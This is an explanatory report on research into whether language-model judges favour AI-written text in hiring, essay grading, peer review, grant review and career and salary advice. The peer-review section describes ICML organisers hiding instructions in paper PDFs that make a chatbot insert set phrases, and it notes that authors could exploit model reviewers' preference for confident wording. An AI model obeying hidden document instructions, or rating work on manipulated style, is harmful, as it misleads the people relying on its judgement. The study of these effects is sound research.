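Even small differences in score can decide who makes a shortlist. The researchers ranked the candidates by each judge's CV scores and split them into a top 25 and a bottom 25. They gave the two groups letters by different models, then counted how many people moved up into the top 25. When the same model wrote every letter, an average of 8.2 per cent of the top group still lost their places. In the worst pairing, where Llama 3.1 8B wrote the top group's letters and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the bottom group's, the rate rose by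 7.3 percentage points, or about 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates. With some individual judges, the increase reached 12.8 points, or about 3.2 candidates.

These are worst cases, in which every stronger candidate used a weak tool and every weaker candidate used a good one. In a real pool, both groups would use a mixture of tools, so the average effect of tool choice should be smaller.

An employer who tests judges on letters alone might reject the one that would be fairest in practice. In this test, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the judge most affected by who wrote the letter when it saw only letters, but the least affected when it also saw CVs. DeepSeek V3.2 became more affected when CVs were added, and was then the most affected of the nine judges.

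The judges mainly rewarded letters that closely resembled the job advert. GPT-4o-mini's letters resembled it most closely and scored 0.44 points above average when judges saw the letters alone. That advantage disappeared when judges also saw the CV. This may be because a letter that echoes the advert looks like evidence of a good fit until the judge can check it against a work history. Measured features of the text explained the scores almost as well as the writer's identity did, so the judges probably responded to style and content rather than recognising particular models.

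Pagan and colleagues argue that their estimates are almost certainly too low, because applicants who use no AI face a larger disadvantage. They base this on earlier studies, including Xu and colleagues'. But the preference for AI text over human text may shrink when a judge sees a full CV and a job advert, and their experiment could not test this because it included no human-written letters. The CVs and adverts were real, but the researchers paired them, and none of the candidates had applied for the jobs.

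### What is known about real hiring

The evidence that language models prefer AI-written applications to human-written ones comes from laboratory tests of older models. Xu and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier. There appears to be no published field test of whether screening products in use favour AI-written applications.

Audits of hiring software usually don't examine whether it favours AI-written applications. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes Galdón-Clavell's audit of a public employment service, which covered about 497,000 records matching candidates with vacancies. Overall results looked equal but hid differences by age and salary. The records run from 2017 to 2022, and nearly all of them predate the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they provide little evidence about chatbot-written applications.

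A newer audit, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), does include job descriptions. Its researchers built 210 résumés by adding or removing qualifications, then ran each one 20 times through four freely downloadable models. This can show whether a model detects that an applicant lacks a required skill, but the researchers tested the models directly, not a product that employers use. A review by Raghavan and colleagues, cited in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), found that vendors of hiring tools offered only limited evidence for their fairness claims and that this evidence was hard to compare.

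Having people interview the candidates a model shortlists would catch only some of the model's mistakes. If a well-written letter gets a weaker candidate shortlisted, an interviewer may notice. But as Pagan and colleagues point out, a strong candidate whom the model rejects never reaches the interview, and neither the candidate nor the employer learns why. People can correct such errors only if they also review some rejected applications.

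A preference for AI-written summaries should also matter less where employers use evidence besides written applications. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which finalists chosen using information from AI-run interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen by résumé screening. The experiments did not examine AI-written text, but they suggest that a résumé can be a weak guide to ability, especially in junior technical jobs.

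An employer could test its own system using applications it received before chatbots were common. It would run each application twice, once as written and once after an AI rewrite that adds no facts. The two versions should go through the full process separately, with the real job description and the usual competing applicants. If the rewritten versions reached the shortlist more often, the difference would show how much the AI wording helped. Human recruiters would still need to judge whether the rewrites had made the applications better.

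## Grading student work

An employer compares applicants with one another, but a grader usually scores one essay at a time against a *rubric*, a list of criteria with marks for each. A grader's preference for AI text therefore gives an essay extra marks. A few extra marks are most likely to change the result when the essay is near a cut-off, such as a pass mark or the threshold for a prize.

Take an invented example. A college gives an award to the top 20 per cent of essays, and marks follow a bell curve. The cut-off is then 0.84 standard deviations above the average, where a standard deviation measures how widely marks are spread. Suppose the grader gives every AI-assisted essay an undeserved bonus of 0.3 standard deviations, which is 3 marks if one standard deviation is 10. An AI-assisted essay now wins if its deserved mark is at least 0.54 standard deviations above average. The chance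 of that is

1 − Φ(0.84 − 0.30) = 1 − Φ(0.54) ≈ 0.29,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*. The bonus raises the essay's chance of an award from 20 to about 29 per cent.

This assumes that too few students use AI to move the cut-off. If half the students used AI, and both halves were equally able, the cut-off would rise to about 1.0 standard deviations. A student's chance of reaching it would then be 24 per cent with AI and 16 per cent without.

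### An older engine that overrates AI essays

The clearest evidence of such a bonus comes from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for admission to postgraduate courses. Trained people score its essays from 0 to 6, alongside e-rater, a program that belongs to the testing organisation ETS and is much older than chatbots. E-rater bases its score on features such as grammatical errors, average word length and the number of distinct parts in the essay.

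*Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) compares human and automated scores for 2,000 essays on two GRE topics, 200 from each of ten language models. The GRE raters didn't know that AI had written any of the essays. For nine of the ten models, the average score from e-rater, the automated scorer, was 0.3 to 0.8 points higher than the raters' average. The table shows results for five of the ten models.

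| Writer | Human average | e-rater average | Humans gave 5 or 6 | e-rater gave 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 61% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | 40.5% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 17% | 94.5% |
| Llama 1 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 | 0% | 34.5% |

With a cut-off score of 5, the human raters would have passed about one in six of Llama 3's essays, while e-rater would have passed nearly all of them. The gap is widest for Llama 1, which wrote the weakest essays. The human raters scored 78 per cent of them at 2 or below, while e-rater scored 78.5 per cent at 4 or above.

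Because the human raters scored the same essays blind, quality cannot explain these gaps unless the raters undervalued AI writing. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) reports that e-rater's median score on GRE essays matched the human rating at every level except 6. That comparison used different essays, but it suggests that e-rater's inflation is largely specific to AI text.

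Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, attributes the result to what e-rater measures. Among human writers, clean grammar and clear organisation tend to go with good reasoning, so a program can use them as signs of it. Chatbots produce clean prose whether or not the argument is good. Hao, a research director at ETS, argues that AI has changed the assumptions behind e-rater and that this does not make e-rater flawed. Students who write their own essays must still compete with essays whose scores are inflated.

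The explanation also suggests that e-rater is not responding to AI authorship itself, and that a person who wrote flawless sentences with little to say might get the same bonus. The Hechinger Report describes a study published in 2012 in which e-rater also tended to inflate the scores of students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong on an English-language test.

### The same essays, opposite verdicts

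Developers train other automated graders on thousands of essays that people have marked, so that the graders learn to predict the marks. Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023), in *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, trained seven such graders on 15,437 essays by American schoolchildren and learners of English. The graders scored 3,023 essays that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written on the same topics. The researchers adjusted the comparison with the human essays for length, because the GPT essays tended to be longer.

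Two of the graders, BERT and RoBERTa, are small language models from before ChatGPT, and they scored the GPT essays 10 to 15 per cent higher than the human ones. With GPT-3.5 as the writer, BERT's averages were about 0.78 for the AI essays and 0.68 for the human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Graders that rely on word lists and counts scored the human essays higher. One averaged 0.65 for GPT-3.5's essays and 0.72 for the human ones. Two older kinds of neural network scored the human essays higher by an even wider margin, 26 to 32 per cent.

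Whether AI essays gain or lose marks depends on the type of grader, and these graders cannot all be right. It is hard to say which were wrong, because no human rated the quality of the GPT essays. BERT and RoBERTa were the most accurate on human essays, but that accuracy may not carry over to AI essays. In the GRE results, e-rater also agrees well with people on human essays and still overrates AI ones.

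The size of the preference also depended on which model wrote the essays and on the task. BERT and RoBERTa favoured GPT-4's essays less than GPT-3.5's. When the task was to respond to a set text, such as describing the mood of a memoir, every grader scored the GPT essays higher.

### Chatbots as graders

There is much less evidence on chatbots that grade essays. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) includes a small test with Estonia's school-leaving exam. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays, and a GPT grader gave 19 of them the maximum of 27 points. The other lost a point for spelling. A version of the same grader instructed to be harsh gave 764 student essays an average of 18.2. Human graders gave the students an average of 13.95, and no student received full marks from both of them.

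The AI essays may have been much better than the students' work. Showing a bias would require human marks for the AI essays too, but the reported averages include human marks only for the students' essays. The maximum mark also hides any differences among the best essays. A GPT model both wrote and graded the AI essays, so any bias could be self-preference rather than a preference for AI text in general.

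*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) includes the human comparison that the Estonian test lacks, but it covers teachers' comments instead of essays. Compared with human experts, language models gave higher scores to feedback they had written themselves and lower scores to feedback by teaching assistants. This looks like self-preference, though a comment on an essay is a different kind of text from an essay.

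Fenollosa, a lecturer, reports on his blog that a model he used to grade student reports rated those "clearly written with ChatGPT" above better reports written by students. He presents this as a preliminary observation. He guessed which reports were AI-written, and he alone judged their quality.

Human graders can also favour AI essays when the rubric rewards what chatbots do well. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three students of Korean language and literature scored six student essays and 24 AI essays out of 100. The AI essays averaged 18.35 points more. Correct spelling and a suitably formal tone accounted for 8.19 of those points, and all three graders gave every AI essay full marks for spelling. The student essays came top or joint top for creativity and natural phrasing, but the graders agreed little on those criteria.

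Six student essays are too few to estimate the usual size of such a gap, but any fair grader using this rubric would have to credit the AI essays for their spelling. No published experiment appears to have had a current chatbot grade both human and AI essays that trained raters also scored blind, so the size of any preference for AI-written essays in grading is unknown and could be zero.

### Length, polish and the pull to the middle

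Many more studies have tested how chatbots mark ordinary student essays. These studies cannot show whether chatbots prefer AI authorship, but they show which features earn marks, and AI text often has some of those features.

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* compared Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash with human markers. The sample was 761 psychology essays by 125 students at three British universities, according to the University of Cambridge. Taken together, the three models gave higher marks to essays with more words, a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences and more connecting words. The effects were small, but the same features had almost no relationship with the human marks. A student who used a chatbot to lengthen an essay and vary its vocabulary might therefore gain marks from a model but not from a human marker.

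*Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) found that human raters, rather than ChatGPT, often rewarded longer essays, and that ChatGPT marked more strictly than they did. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports that AI tends to mark more leniently than humans. Strictness and a preference for longer essays both seem to vary among model graders.

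Studies more consistently find that models give less extreme marks than people do. In the OpRaise study, every model gave essays that people had marked at 75 several points less on average, and essays marked at 50 several points more. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites two earlier studies with similar results.

GPT-4's habit of marking weak essays too high and the best essays too low could help AI-written essays even if it has no preference for them. In *Validity Arguments*, GPT-4's median score for GRE essays was a point above the human score when people gave 1, 2 or 3, and a point below it when they gave 6. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, people gave 93 per cent of GPT-4o's essays a 4 or a 5. If GPT-4 marked those essays as it marked the students', they would keep their scores, while the best human essays would drop to 5 and tie with many of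 them, making it harder for the best writers to win an award for outstanding work.

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that language models pick up clues to a writer's background from style alone. A chatbot's rewrite may remove those clues. If the mark then goes up, the grader may have been penalising a second-language writer's phrasing, for example, rather than favouring AI-written text.

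### Where automated marks count

Texas has used an automated engine since December 2023 to score written answers in its state school tests, and people review about a quarter of the scores. According to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), more than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026. Schools asked for 64,489 rescores, three times as many as the year before, and the state raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had given 58 per cent of the raised scores and people had given 42 per cent. Computers score most of the answers, so these figures do not suggest that they make more mistakes than people. The comparison is limited, though, because schools chose which answers to send back and people may have scored the harder ones.

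New Jersey introduced new state tests in 2026 that rely more on AI to score essays and short answers, with some human markers. World Journal's *AI評分學生作文 新州全州測驗引批評* reports that the system comes from Cambium Assessment, which also built the system that produced 1,400 wrong scores in Massachusetts the year before. Estonia has not decided whether to use AI in its exams, and ERR News' *Harno* quotes an official who says that human graders will always be central.

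Texas officials say the engine that scores the state's exams differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT. It was trained on thousands of answers that people had already marked, so it is closer to the graders that Bevilacqua and colleagues tested. Students also have little chance to submit AI text in supervised exams. Hao points out that the problem is greatest in work that students write unsupervised.

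AI text is now common in student work. The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI* covers a December 2025 survey of 1,054 British undergraduates. Twelve per cent said they had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 3 per cent in the 2024 survey, and 25 per cent said they had edited such text before submitting it.

Some teachers in the United States also use AI to help grade classroom work (Peetz Stephens, 2026, *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing*). In Britain, staff at 38 colleges and universities have tried AI marking tools in pilots run by Jisc, a body that supports technology in education. According to FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach*, they found that the safest use was feedback on work that does not count towards a final grade. They also found it hard in practice to keep a person checking the marks.

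## Reviewing research papers and grant proposals

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, other researchers review it and recommend whether to accept it. In machine learning, the leading venues are conferences such as ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Each paper there usually gets three or four reviews with a numerical rating, and a senior researcher called an area chair weighs them. ICLR publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so much of the evidence on AI in peer review comes from ICLR.

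### How models enter review

Submissions have grown faster than the supply of reviewers. ICML received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose 42 per cent after the release of ChatGPT, and that the journal's editors attribute nearly all of the rise to heavily AI-written manuscripts.

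Many reviewers use a chatbot privately. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 53 per cent of reviewers said they used AI. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, of which a detector had classed 21 per cent as AI-generated. That figure is approximate, because detectors often mistake human reviews polished by a chatbot for fully generated ones.

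Conferences also use models officially. AAAI 2026 gave every main-track paper one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. According to Baumann and colleagues, survey participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, such as spotting technical errors, but thought they were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and contain technical errors.

Letting reviewers use AI in limited ways seems to change the outcome very little. Among ICML 2026 papers whose authors would accept AI-assisted reviewing, Kim and colleagues randomly moved 1,686 to reviewers who were not allowed to use AI. The conference accepted 27.0 per cent of those papers and 26.5 per cent of the 15,191 others. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 respectively, on a scale from 1 to 6.

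The two groups differed less than the design intended. Some reviewers in the second group were also under the ban, and 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted in a survey after the conference that they had used a model anyway. The trial also did not compare AI-written papers with human ones, so it cannot show whether AI assistance helps one kind of author more than the other.

### What conferences and journals allow

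ICML 2026 had two policies for reviewers. One banned language models altogether. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses, judge quality or write the review. To enforce the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the PDFs that told a chatbot to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. They caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers, and rejected 497 of those papers.

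Fichtl and colleagues collected the rules for reviewers at 111 leading venues in May 2026.

| Rule for reviewers | AI and language-technology conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| AI prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Some uses allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| Venue runs its own AI reviewing | 1 | 1 |

Conferences that allow reviewers some use of AI mainly allow it for help with language. Of the 18 medical journals that allow some use, 15 forbid reviewers from uploading the manuscript, which is confidential until publication.

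Even specialists disagree about what some conferences' rules say. Baumann and colleagues list ICLR 2026 among the conferences that let reviewers use a model to write reviews, while *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) states that ICLR forbids it.

Authors usually have more freedom than reviewers to use AI. ICML's 2026 call for papers allowed them to use language models in both writing and research. At a venue that also lets reviewers use AI, an AI-assisted paper can receive an AI-assisted review without anyone breaking a rule.

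### A simulation in which AI papers win

Laurito and colleagues found that models chose AI-written abstracts more often than people did. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whole papers instead, in *LLM-REVal*. They took 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, on ten topics, and had DeepSeek models write a paper from the keywords of each. In a separate run, a DeepSeek model simulated the whole review, playing three reviewers, the authors who reply to them and the area chair. Each paper's final score was the average of seven ratings from 1 to 10, and a paper scoring at least 6 counted as accepted.

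| | Average score | Accepted | Won its pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 5.94 | 49% | 26% |
| AI papers | 6.21 | 78% | 66% |

The remaining 8 per cent of pairs were ties. A gap of less than 0.3 points made such a difference to acceptance because so many papers scored close to 6.

Self-preference alone does not explain the result. On three of the topics, Li and colleagues also used reviewer models from other companies. GPT-4o scored the AI papers 0.18 points higher than the human ones, and a small Gemini 2.5 model scored them 0.35 points higher. The difference was 0.26 points for DeepSeek, whose models had written the AI papers.

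To find out whether the AI papers were really better, the researchers showed the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead to 13 people with at least graduate-level training in computer science. Two people judged each pair without knowing which paper was which. They preferred the human paper in 56.7 per cent of verdicts and the AI paper in 33.3 per cent, and called the rest ties.

People favoured the human paper in 17 verdicts and the AI paper in 10, with 3 ties. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time, so the check does not establish that they prefer the human papers. It does show that they did not share the preference of the model, which had scored the AI paper higher in all 15 pairs. The researchers had removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to disguise them, which probably made those papers less convincing.

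However, the pairs with the widest gaps were also the ones where the model's scores were most likely to be wrong, so people might agree with the model more often on the other 85 pairs. Only seven of the 13 readers had reviewed papers before, and three were authors of the study.

A more serious problem is that nobody ran the experiments described in the AI papers. To save time, Li and colleagues had the model predict the results. A model reviewer that took those results at face value might have rewarded impressive findings rather than AI-style prose. The made-up findings deserved no scientific credit, but failing to detect them is a different fault from preferring AI writing.

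In another test, which gives better evidence about wording, the team had a model rephrase human papers paragraph by paragraph without changing the content. When the model had rephrased 40 per cent of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, a gain almost as large as the AI papers' lead. Wording may therefore account for much of that lead, provided the rephrasing did not change how clear the content was.

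### How weak papers can create an appearance of favouritism

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for the same preference in more than 125,000 pairs of real papers and their reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written, and called a text AI-assisted if the estimate was above 15 per cent. The table shows the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10.

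| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews to both AI-assisted and human-written papers, but the difference was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. This looks like favouritism, but it could also arise if reviewers who use AI are lenient towards all weak papers and more of the AI-assisted papers are weak.

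Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that human reviewers give every weak paper a 3 and every strong paper a 7, while a model reviewer gives every weak paper a 5 and every strong paper a 7, regardless of who wrote it. Suppose also that 80 of 100 AI-assisted papers are weak, compared with 40 of 100 human papers.

| | Weak papers | Strong papers | Average from human reviewers | Average from model | Difference |
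|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted papers | 80 | 20 | 3.8 | 5.4 | +1.6 |
| Human papers | 40 | 60 | 5.4 | 6.2 | +0.8 |

The model gives every weak paper the same 2 extra points, whether or not AI helped write it. It seems to favour AI-assisted papers, by an average of 0.8 points, only because more of them are weak.

Both conditions held at ICLR. Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper as a measure of its quality. Among papers rated 3 or lower in that review, 6.2 per cent were AI-assisted, compared with 2.2 per cent of those rated 8 or higher. Scores for the weakest papers were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher in AI-assisted reviews than in human ones, and the gap closed as quality rose.

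A fairer test compares reviews of the same paper. Sharma and colleagues found 10,945 papers with at least one human and one AI-assisted review. Scores in the AI-assisted reviews were higher than those in the human reviews by 0.34 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.24 points for human papers. This comparison reduced the apparent favouritism from 0.38 to 0.10 points, and the remaining difference was not quite statistically significant.

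Leniency towards weak papers could account for all of that remainder. In the sample that the researchers sorted by quality, about 52 per cent of AI-assisted papers were in the weakest group, compared with about 28 per cent of human ones. If every weak paper gains 0.45 points, AI-assisted papers should gain more on average by

(0.52 − 0.28) × 0.45 ≈ 0.11 points.

The evidence against favouritism is still incomplete. When Sharma and colleagues compared different papers of middling quality, AI-assisted reviews appeared to favour AI-assisted papers by about half a point. Comparing reviews of the same paper did not confirm this. The differences were +0.08 points for papers rated 5 and −0.09 for those rated 6, but these groups contained only 66 and 65 AI-assisted papers, too few to rule out a moderate preference.

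The analysis also uses human ratings to measure quality. If human reviewers mark down prose that sounds like a chatbot's, some AI-assisted papers in the weakest group were better than their ratings suggest, and part of the language models' apparent leniency towards those papers was fairer scoring.

### When a model writes the whole review

The people who used AI in real reviews could have changed or ignored its suggestions, so Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review papers by itself. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7. A reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 without reading it would seem to favour AI-assisted papers. Its scores would exceed the human averages above by 2.35 points for AI-assisted papers and only 1.38 points for human-written ones, because human reviewers gave the AI-assisted papers lower scores.

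GPT-4o's actual results were similar. At ICLR 2025, its ratings were 2.25 points above human reviewers' ratings for AI-assisted papers and 1.62 points above for human-written papers. Among accepted papers, which human reviewers had given more similar ratings, the two gaps were almost equal. This supports the leniency explanation, but the accepted papers exclude most of the weak and borderline ones, where favouritism would matter most.

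Other models are lenient too. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers. It overrated papers that people had rated poorly, but was closer to people's ratings on the highly rated ones. Fichtl and colleagues tested three models on 50 papers from ICLR 2026. The average score was 4.3 from human reviewers, 6.8 from GPT-5, and 7.9 from both Llama 4 and Qwen3. Human reviewers rated accepted papers 1.53 points above rejected ones. The difference was 0.87 for GPT-5 and close to zero for Llama 4 and Qwen3, which made those two models' scores almost useless for choosing between papers.

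Real reviews written with AI inflate scores much less. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, about 9,000 AI-written reviews from ICLR 2026 gave an average score of 4.43, and a similar number of human reviews averaged 4.13. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of earlier ICLR reviews in which AI-assisted reviews scored the same papers about 0.14 points higher than human ones. Reviewers may be lowering the scores a chatbot suggests, or choosing the score themselves and using the chatbot only to write the text.

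Leniency also depends on the task. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the existing reviews of 230 papers and asked it for a final decision, it accepted 19 per cent, whereas the real area chairs had accepted 47 per cent.

However, leniency towards weak papers does not explain the results of *LLM-REVal*. A lenient reviewer would raise the scores of weak AI papers towards those of better human papers, but would have no reason to score them higher. At ICLR, AI-assisted papers scored below human papers even when the reviews were AI-assisted. In the *LLM-REVal* simulation, the AI papers scored above the human ones, which suggests that the model gave higher scores for something in them, such as their style or their invented results.

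The two studies also cover different situations. Sharma and colleagues examined papers that people had written with some help from AI, and the reviews they examined were mostly by people with similar help. Li and colleagues examined papers and reviews produced entirely by models. Real conferences may have no general bias towards AI-assisted papers today but could develop one if they hand whole reviews to models.

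### Changing the language but not the research

In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested how model reviewers respond to style by giving them different versions of the same paper. They took 504 ICLR 2026 submissions, half accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one in four ways.

Two versions differed in how varied their vocabulary and sentence structure were. Linguists have found more of this variety in academic English by native speakers. Both versions were grammatical and fit to publish. Of the other two, one was confident, using words such as "clearly" and "demonstrates", and the other was cautious, using words such as "may" and "suggests".

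The researchers instructed Claude to leave the claims, evidence and structure alone. Claude rewrote one section at a time without seeing the others, which made it harder to bring in new material. The researchers found that between 57 and 80 per cent of sentences were identical to the originals and that, by automated measures, the meaning was nearly unchanged. Six models reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. The table shows how often each version scored higher than its counterpart; the remaining pairs tied.

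| Reviewer | Confident higher | Cautious higher | Native-style higher | Non-native-style higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 17% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 19% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 33% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 24% | 19% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 19% | 17% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 37% | 34% |

All six models favoured the confident version by a statistically significant margin, and none significantly favoured native or non-native style. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21 per cent of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8 per cent only in their cautious one. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 5.6 and 1 per cent.

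The rewrites might have been too subtle to reveal a preference for native style. To check this, the researchers told the reviewers to give substantial weight to language. Most of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then clearly favoured the native-style version, so the method can detect such a preference. The study did not test papers with grammatical errors.

Confidence seems to affect scores mainly because the models penalise heavy hedging. All six models scored the cautious version below the original paper, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident version significantly above it. The cautious versions also hedged unusually often, with 13.6 hedging words per 1,000, compared with 1.5 in the originals.

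A fair reviewer might have some reason to mark the cautious versions down, because "this method may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "this method improves accuracy", even when the data are the same. The cautious versions also scored lowest on the automated check of factual consistency, at 0.895 out of 1, though removing the hedging and emphatic words raised this to 0.935.

Claude Opus 5 wrote every version, so the experiment does not compare AI text with human text. It identifies one way AI help could raise a paper's score. If a chatbot removes an author's "may" and "perhaps", a model reviewer may rate the paper higher even though the research is no better. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did not measure whether chatbots usually make papers sound more certain. Authors can also exploit such weaknesses deliberately, which is one reason Baumann and colleagues argue that today's models should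 not write reviews.

### Grant proposals

Research funders have been stricter than most conferences, and some limit how applicants as well as reviewers may use AI. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) banned reviewers from using generative AI. In July 2025, it announced that it would no longer treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' own ideas. It also capped applications at six per lead researcher per year, after some had submitted very large numbers.

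Other funders have been less strict with applicants. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation barred reviewers from uploading proposals to AI tools it had not approved, and encouraged applicants to say how they had used AI. UK Research and Innovation announced in 2024 that assessors must not use generative AI, but allowed applicants to use it responsibly. These rules may have changed since then.

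None of the experiments described here used grant proposals, and their results may not carry over to them. Unlike a paper, which reports finished work, a proposal asks for money to do work that might fail, so a panel has to judge whether the question is worth answering and whether the applicants are likely to answer it. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* found that a model could tell whether a finance paper was correct and clearly written, but not whether it mattered. A model with the same weakness would be poor at judging whether a proposal's question is worth answering, which is the most important part of grant review.

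Confident language could also have a different effect in proposals. A proposal has few results to hedge, and applicants can be more convincing when they admit what might go wrong than when they promise success. A model that penalised caution would then favour the worse plan, but nobody has shown that models judge proposals this way.

Favouritism would be harder to detect in grant review than at ICLR, because funders seldom publish rejected proposals or their reviews. If weaker applicants rely more on AI, models could again appear to favour AI-written proposals when they do not. To rule this out, a funder would need to have people and models review the same proposals, and measure the proposals' quality independently of both sets of reviews.

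## Advice on careers, investments and automation

When a student asks a chatbot what to study, the chatbot produces the options itself and has no text to judge, so a preference for AI-written text cannot explain its answer. The answer may still favour AI by recommending AI-related options too often or overrating them. Trabelsi and colleagues tested for this bias in three experiments on the same 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. The models could not search the web, so their answers came from their training and the prompt.

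### How often AI appears in lists of recommendations

In the first experiment, each model answered 20 questions about investments, study, careers and start-ups, each worded in five ways. A typical question was "What are the top 5 skills to learn right now?" The model had to list five answers, strongest first, without explaining them. The researchers counted an answer as AI-related if it contained a term such as "AI" or "machine learning".

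AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists. When it did, the highest AI item had an average rank of 1.23, so it was usually first.

| Topic | Lists that included AI | Average rank of the highest AI item |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | 99% | 1.02 |
| Study | 99% | 1.07 |
| Careers | 61% | 1.74 |
| Investments | 41% | 1.32 |

Trabelsi and colleagues call this result prominence, not bias. If AI really is one of the five best sectors for a start-up, a perfect adviser would list it every time.

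The wording of the questions probably raised the figures. Every question asked for the top, best or most promising options at present. *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?* (2026), an anonymous study cited by Trabelsi and colleagues, found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often. The 75 per cent figure may not apply to a student who says that she likes animals and dislikes maths, because she is asking a different kind of question.

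The choice of topics also affects the results. Three of the five start-up questions asked for ideas for software, products or online subscription services. Any idea with "AI" in its name counted, so an "AI-powered invoicing tool" would count as much as advice to found an AI laboratory. Two of the five investment questions asked about asset classes and portfolio strategies, where AI hardly fits as an answer. That may partly explain why AI appeared in fewer investment lists.

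### Salary estimates for AI jobs

Trabelsi and colleagues used official wage records to test for bias. US employers who want to hire a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa must file details of the job with the Department of Labor, including the *prevailing wage*, which is the standard pay for that kind of work in the area. The researchers matched 1,002 filings for jobs with AI titles to 1,002 others from the same year, state, industry, occupation and pay level. Each model then estimated each job's annual salary from its title and a few other details, such as the location and industry.

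On average, the models overestimated pay by 11.0 per cent for AI jobs and 3.5 per cent for other jobs, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. All 11 models overestimated pay more for AI jobs, and the difference ranged from 4.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash. One of the 11, Qwen3.6 27B, had also decided which job titles counted as AI. But a human expert agreed with it on 190 of 200 titles, and leaving out its salary estimates barely changed the result.

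The AI jobs might still have differed from the others in ways that the matching missed. The researchers therefore took 495 pairs, each with one AI job and one non-AI job, and gave the models each job's details twice, changing only the title. The AI title raised the models' salary estimates by an average of 10.2 per cent.

Some increase was justified, because the recorded wage was 2.7 per cent higher for the AI jobs in these pairs. Dividing one ratio by the other gives the excess:

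1.1017 / 1.0266 ≈ 1.073.

Suppose a model estimates that a job with an ordinary title pays $100,000. For the same job with an AI title, the records would support about $102,660, but the model estimates $110,170, which is 7.3 per cent too high.

The test swapped the whole title, so it cannot isolate the effect of the word "AI". One title in a pair may also sound more senior than the other. Trabelsi and colleagues would have preferred titles that differed only in that word, but the filings contained too few.

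A more serious problem is that the prevailing wage is only a minimum for these visas, and employers can offer more. The researchers asked for the salary but compared the answer with the prevailing wage. If firms pay AI specialists further above the prevailing wage than they pay other programmers, the real premium is larger than 2.7 per cent and some of the apparent excess is accurate. The filings also record the pay each employer offered, so comparing the answers with those figures could help settle the question.

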